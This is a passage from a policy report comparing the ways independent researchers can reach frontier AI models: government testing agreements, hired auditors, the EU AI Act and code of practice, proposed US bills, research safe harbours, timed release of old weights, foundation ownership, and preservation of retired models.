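The results mainly serve the government and the labs. The agreements allow testing in classified settings, and NIST did not promise to publish anything. The agreements also depend on politics, since CAISI renegotiated its earlier ones to match the current administration's priorities.

A June 2026 executive order set up a voluntary process for vetting top models for national security risks (O'Brien, 2026, *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting*). Developers may give the government up to 30 days with a model before releasing it to trusted partners, according to the law firm Taft in *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. The order rules out using this process to create a mandatory licence.

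Labs also invite private evaluators. Anthropic's *Voluntary commitments* names METR alongside CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute. More such work should follow from an accord that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed with President Trump on 29 September. It calls for each company to set up an internal monitoring team and hire an external auditor by the end of the year (Faisal, 2026, *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*). The companies also set January dates for control standards and board reviews (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). The accord is nonbinding (Political Wire, 2026, *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*), and there is no penalty for missing the year-end date (Faisal, 2026).

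Auditors have a reason to please a lab that chooses and pays them. In a September letter to the Senate, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups, including Consumer Reports and FAR.AI, asked for mandatory, independent audits. They argued that voluntary transparency reaches "only as far as tech companies will allow".

### What the law requires and what Congress might add

The EU's AI Act already requires developers to evaluate general-purpose models that pose systemic risks, and it presumes such risks in any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5 falls below that threshold, but the European Commission can also designate models below it as posing systemic risks. The Act does not require every developer to hire an outside tester. However, the Commission's AI Office can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts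 to do so, and it can demand access to the model through an interface or to its source code.

The EU's voluntary code of practice, from July 2025, goes further. Developers that sign its safety chapter agree to have independent outsiders evaluate their riskiest models, except when a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or when they can't find a qualified evaluator. After release, they must give some outside evaluators free access to the most capable version, to its reasoning, and to the version with the fewest safeguards. They may not retaliate against evaluators who test in good faith and follow the disclosure rules, and they normally can't delay publication by more than 30 business days. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI signed the safety chapter in 2025, while Meta refused to sign the code.

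In the United States, three bills before Congress would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare them:

| Bill | Who would test models | Main power over developers |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Models must meet government safety standards, even for internal use |
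| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Advanced models need approval before release |
| FRONTIER Act | Independent verification organisations | Government can block dangerous models, but sets no binding safety standards |

Of the bills, the SAFE AI Act would give evaluators the closest view of closed models, but most of its measures would start 18 months after it became law. If that happened in January 2027, they would start in mid-2028, several generations of models from now. As Hashim and colleagues describe the bills, none would give university researchers their own access.

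### Legal protection for good-faith research

Researchers can also test a public model without joining any programme, but they risk losing their account or facing a lawsuit. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research. Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who was investigating whether its image generator plagiarised. Much of the research used Llama instead, partly because a researcher who runs a downloaded model has no account to suspend.

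Longpre et al. drew these accounts from their own experience and conversations with colleagues, so the accounts can't show how common suspensions were. They may also understate the problem because they leave out people who were too worried to start.

They asked companies for two commitments. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would promise not to sue researchers who follow its disclosure rules, for instance by reporting a flaw promptly and keeping the details private for an agreed period, usually 90 days. The company could not decide alone who had acted in good faith. The promise would prevent civil claims by the company but not criminal charges.

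Under a technical safe harbour, the company would also try not to suspend researchers' accounts. This is harder to arrange, because a researcher testing whether a model will explain how to build a weapon looks just like someone who wants to build one. Longpre and colleagues suggest that a university or other trusted body vet researchers and give them access through its own account, for which it would be responsible. Otherwise, a company could offer an independent appeal and restore accounts it had wrongly suspended.

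Companies have adopted parts of the proposal. OpenAI extended its legal protection to academic research on model safety after reading an early draft of it, and now offers researchers an appeal, though not necessarily an independent one. But Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) found that no major developer offered comprehensive protection.

In January 2026, HackerOne, which runs programmes that reward people for finding security flaws, launched a standard safe harbour for AI research (HackerOne, 2026). Companies that adopt it promise not to sue researchers over authorised work and to support them if others do. CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have generally kept tighter control of their own programmes. Anthropic, for example, says it supports researchers' right to publish security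 vulnerabilities, but its disclosure policy requires them to notify the company first.

The US Justice Department said in 2022 that it would not prosecute good-faith security research, but HackerOne's chief legal officer told CyberScoop that the policy does not necessarily cover all AI research. For instance, a study of whether a model flatters its users may not count as security research.

### Why Redis could break its promise

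Most of these arrangements last only as long as the lab wants them to, and a public promise can mean little when the company that makes it keeps full control. In 2018, just after restricting the licence of some add-on modules, the company behind Redis told users that the core program would always stay under the BSD licence. It dropped that licence in March 2024. By then it had a different chief executive, and Salvatore Sanfilippo, the program's creator, had left. The BSD licence did not oblige the company to publish the next version on the same terms.

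KDE, the free desktop project, had a contract with the owners of Qt. Schoen and colleagues found that KDE never needed the contract's fallback terms, because Qt's owners generally released more than they had to. The contract may have encouraged this, or the owners may have had their own commercial reasons to stay open. Either way, KDE could have enforced its agreement, while Redis's users had only a blog post to rely on.

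A lab could make a similar contract with a university or a government institute. It would deposit a copy of a model's weights, and if it stopped giving researchers access itself, the institution could publish the weights or let researchers use them. The lab would probably object that a second copy gives thieves a second target. That objection is strong for its newest model but weaker for a model it no longer sells.

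### Timed release of old weights

A lab could also promise to publish each model's weights after a fixed delay, like the change date in the Business Source License. With an 18-month delay, at the recent pace of about 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index, a model would be about 21 points behind the best closed model when its weights were published. In early 2026 the best open-weight model was 8 points behind, so the newly published model would be about 13 points weaker than one anyone could already download. Publishing it would usually add little danger, though the model might still be unusually good at something harmful. Safety researchers would gain the weights of a model that many people had used.

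A lab's promise to release a closed model later is harder to enforce than a change date in a software license. Users of a program with a change date already have the code, so the vendor cannot stop the license from changing. Outsiders don't have a closed model's weights until the lab publishes them, so the lab can break its promise by not publishing.

In February 2025, Elon Musk said that his company xAI would open each model once its successor was fully out, and that Grok 2 should be open within a few months. xAI published Grok 2's weights that August, but under a more restrictive licence than the Apache 2.0 licence it had used for Grok-1 in March 2024. Musk then said Grok 3 would be open in about six months, which would have been February 2026. xAI may have missed that date, since none of the four models that Lambert's timeline lists for 2026 is from xAI. This is only weak evidence, because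 Lambert lists key models and Grok 3 was already old.

Schoen and colleagues would call Musk's rule event-driven, because the release of one version triggers the opening of the previous one. They found that software companies now prefer fixed dates. A fixed date is easier to check than Musk's rule, because xAI can decide when a successor is "fully out". Retirement would be a clearer trigger. The developers of Onivim 2, a code editor, published each version under the MIT licence after 18 months, and put the whole program under that licence when they stopped work in 2021.

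### Foundations and retired models

Foundation ownership would take the decision away from the lab. Foster thinks forks are unlikely to be relicensed, which may make them safer for users. A foundation that owned a model's weights could offer researchers the same assurance, but no leading lab has given a closed model to one. A foundation also could not make the lab hand over its next model.

Preserving retired models is a smaller step. In November 2025 Anthropic committed to keeping the weights of every model it has publicly released for at least as long as the company exists. This prevents a permanent loss, but researchers can't repeat an experiment on a model that is stored and not available to run.

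Reopening a retired model doesn't have to cost much. Storage is cheap, and renting the chips to run even a model the size of Kimi K3 in compressed form costs about $5,500 to $11,000 a week. A lab could load each retired model for a week or two a year and let researchers book time on it. Compression slightly changes a model's answers, so repeating an earlier experiment exactly would require the original weights and roughly twice as many chips or more.

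### The options compared

| Arrangement | Level of access | Independence from the lab | Permanence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research credits | Queries to public models | Researchers choose the topic, but the lab approves the grant | One year at OpenAI; the lab can suspend accounts |
| Anthropic Fellows | Mentoring and computing funds | Low; staff propose projects | Four months |
| Anthropic's usage-data pilot | Categories and counts, no conversations | Free to publish; the lab picks partners and data | One study each |
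| Remote experiments on internals | Activations of open-weight models | High | As long as the service has funding |
| US government testing | Unreleased models, often with fewer safeguards | High, but results may stay secret | Either side can renegotiate |
| Hired auditors | Whatever the contract allows | The lab chooses and pays | As long as the contract |
| EU code of practice | Public models, their reasoning and versions with fewer safeguards | The lab sets selection criteria but cannot block publication for long | As long as the lab remains a signatory |
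| Legal safe harbour | Queries to public models | High | The company can change its policy |
| Timed release | Full weights of old models | High after release | Permanent after release, uncertain before |
| Foundation ownership | Potentially full weights | High | Lasting for existing models only |
| Preservation of retired models | None unless the lab reloads them | Low | As long as the company exists |

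A researcher who expects to publish findings a lab may not welcome would do best with downloaded weights, even old ones, because the lab cannot take them back. The EU code offers the best terms on paper for studying the newest closed models, but only to evaluators whom the labs admit.
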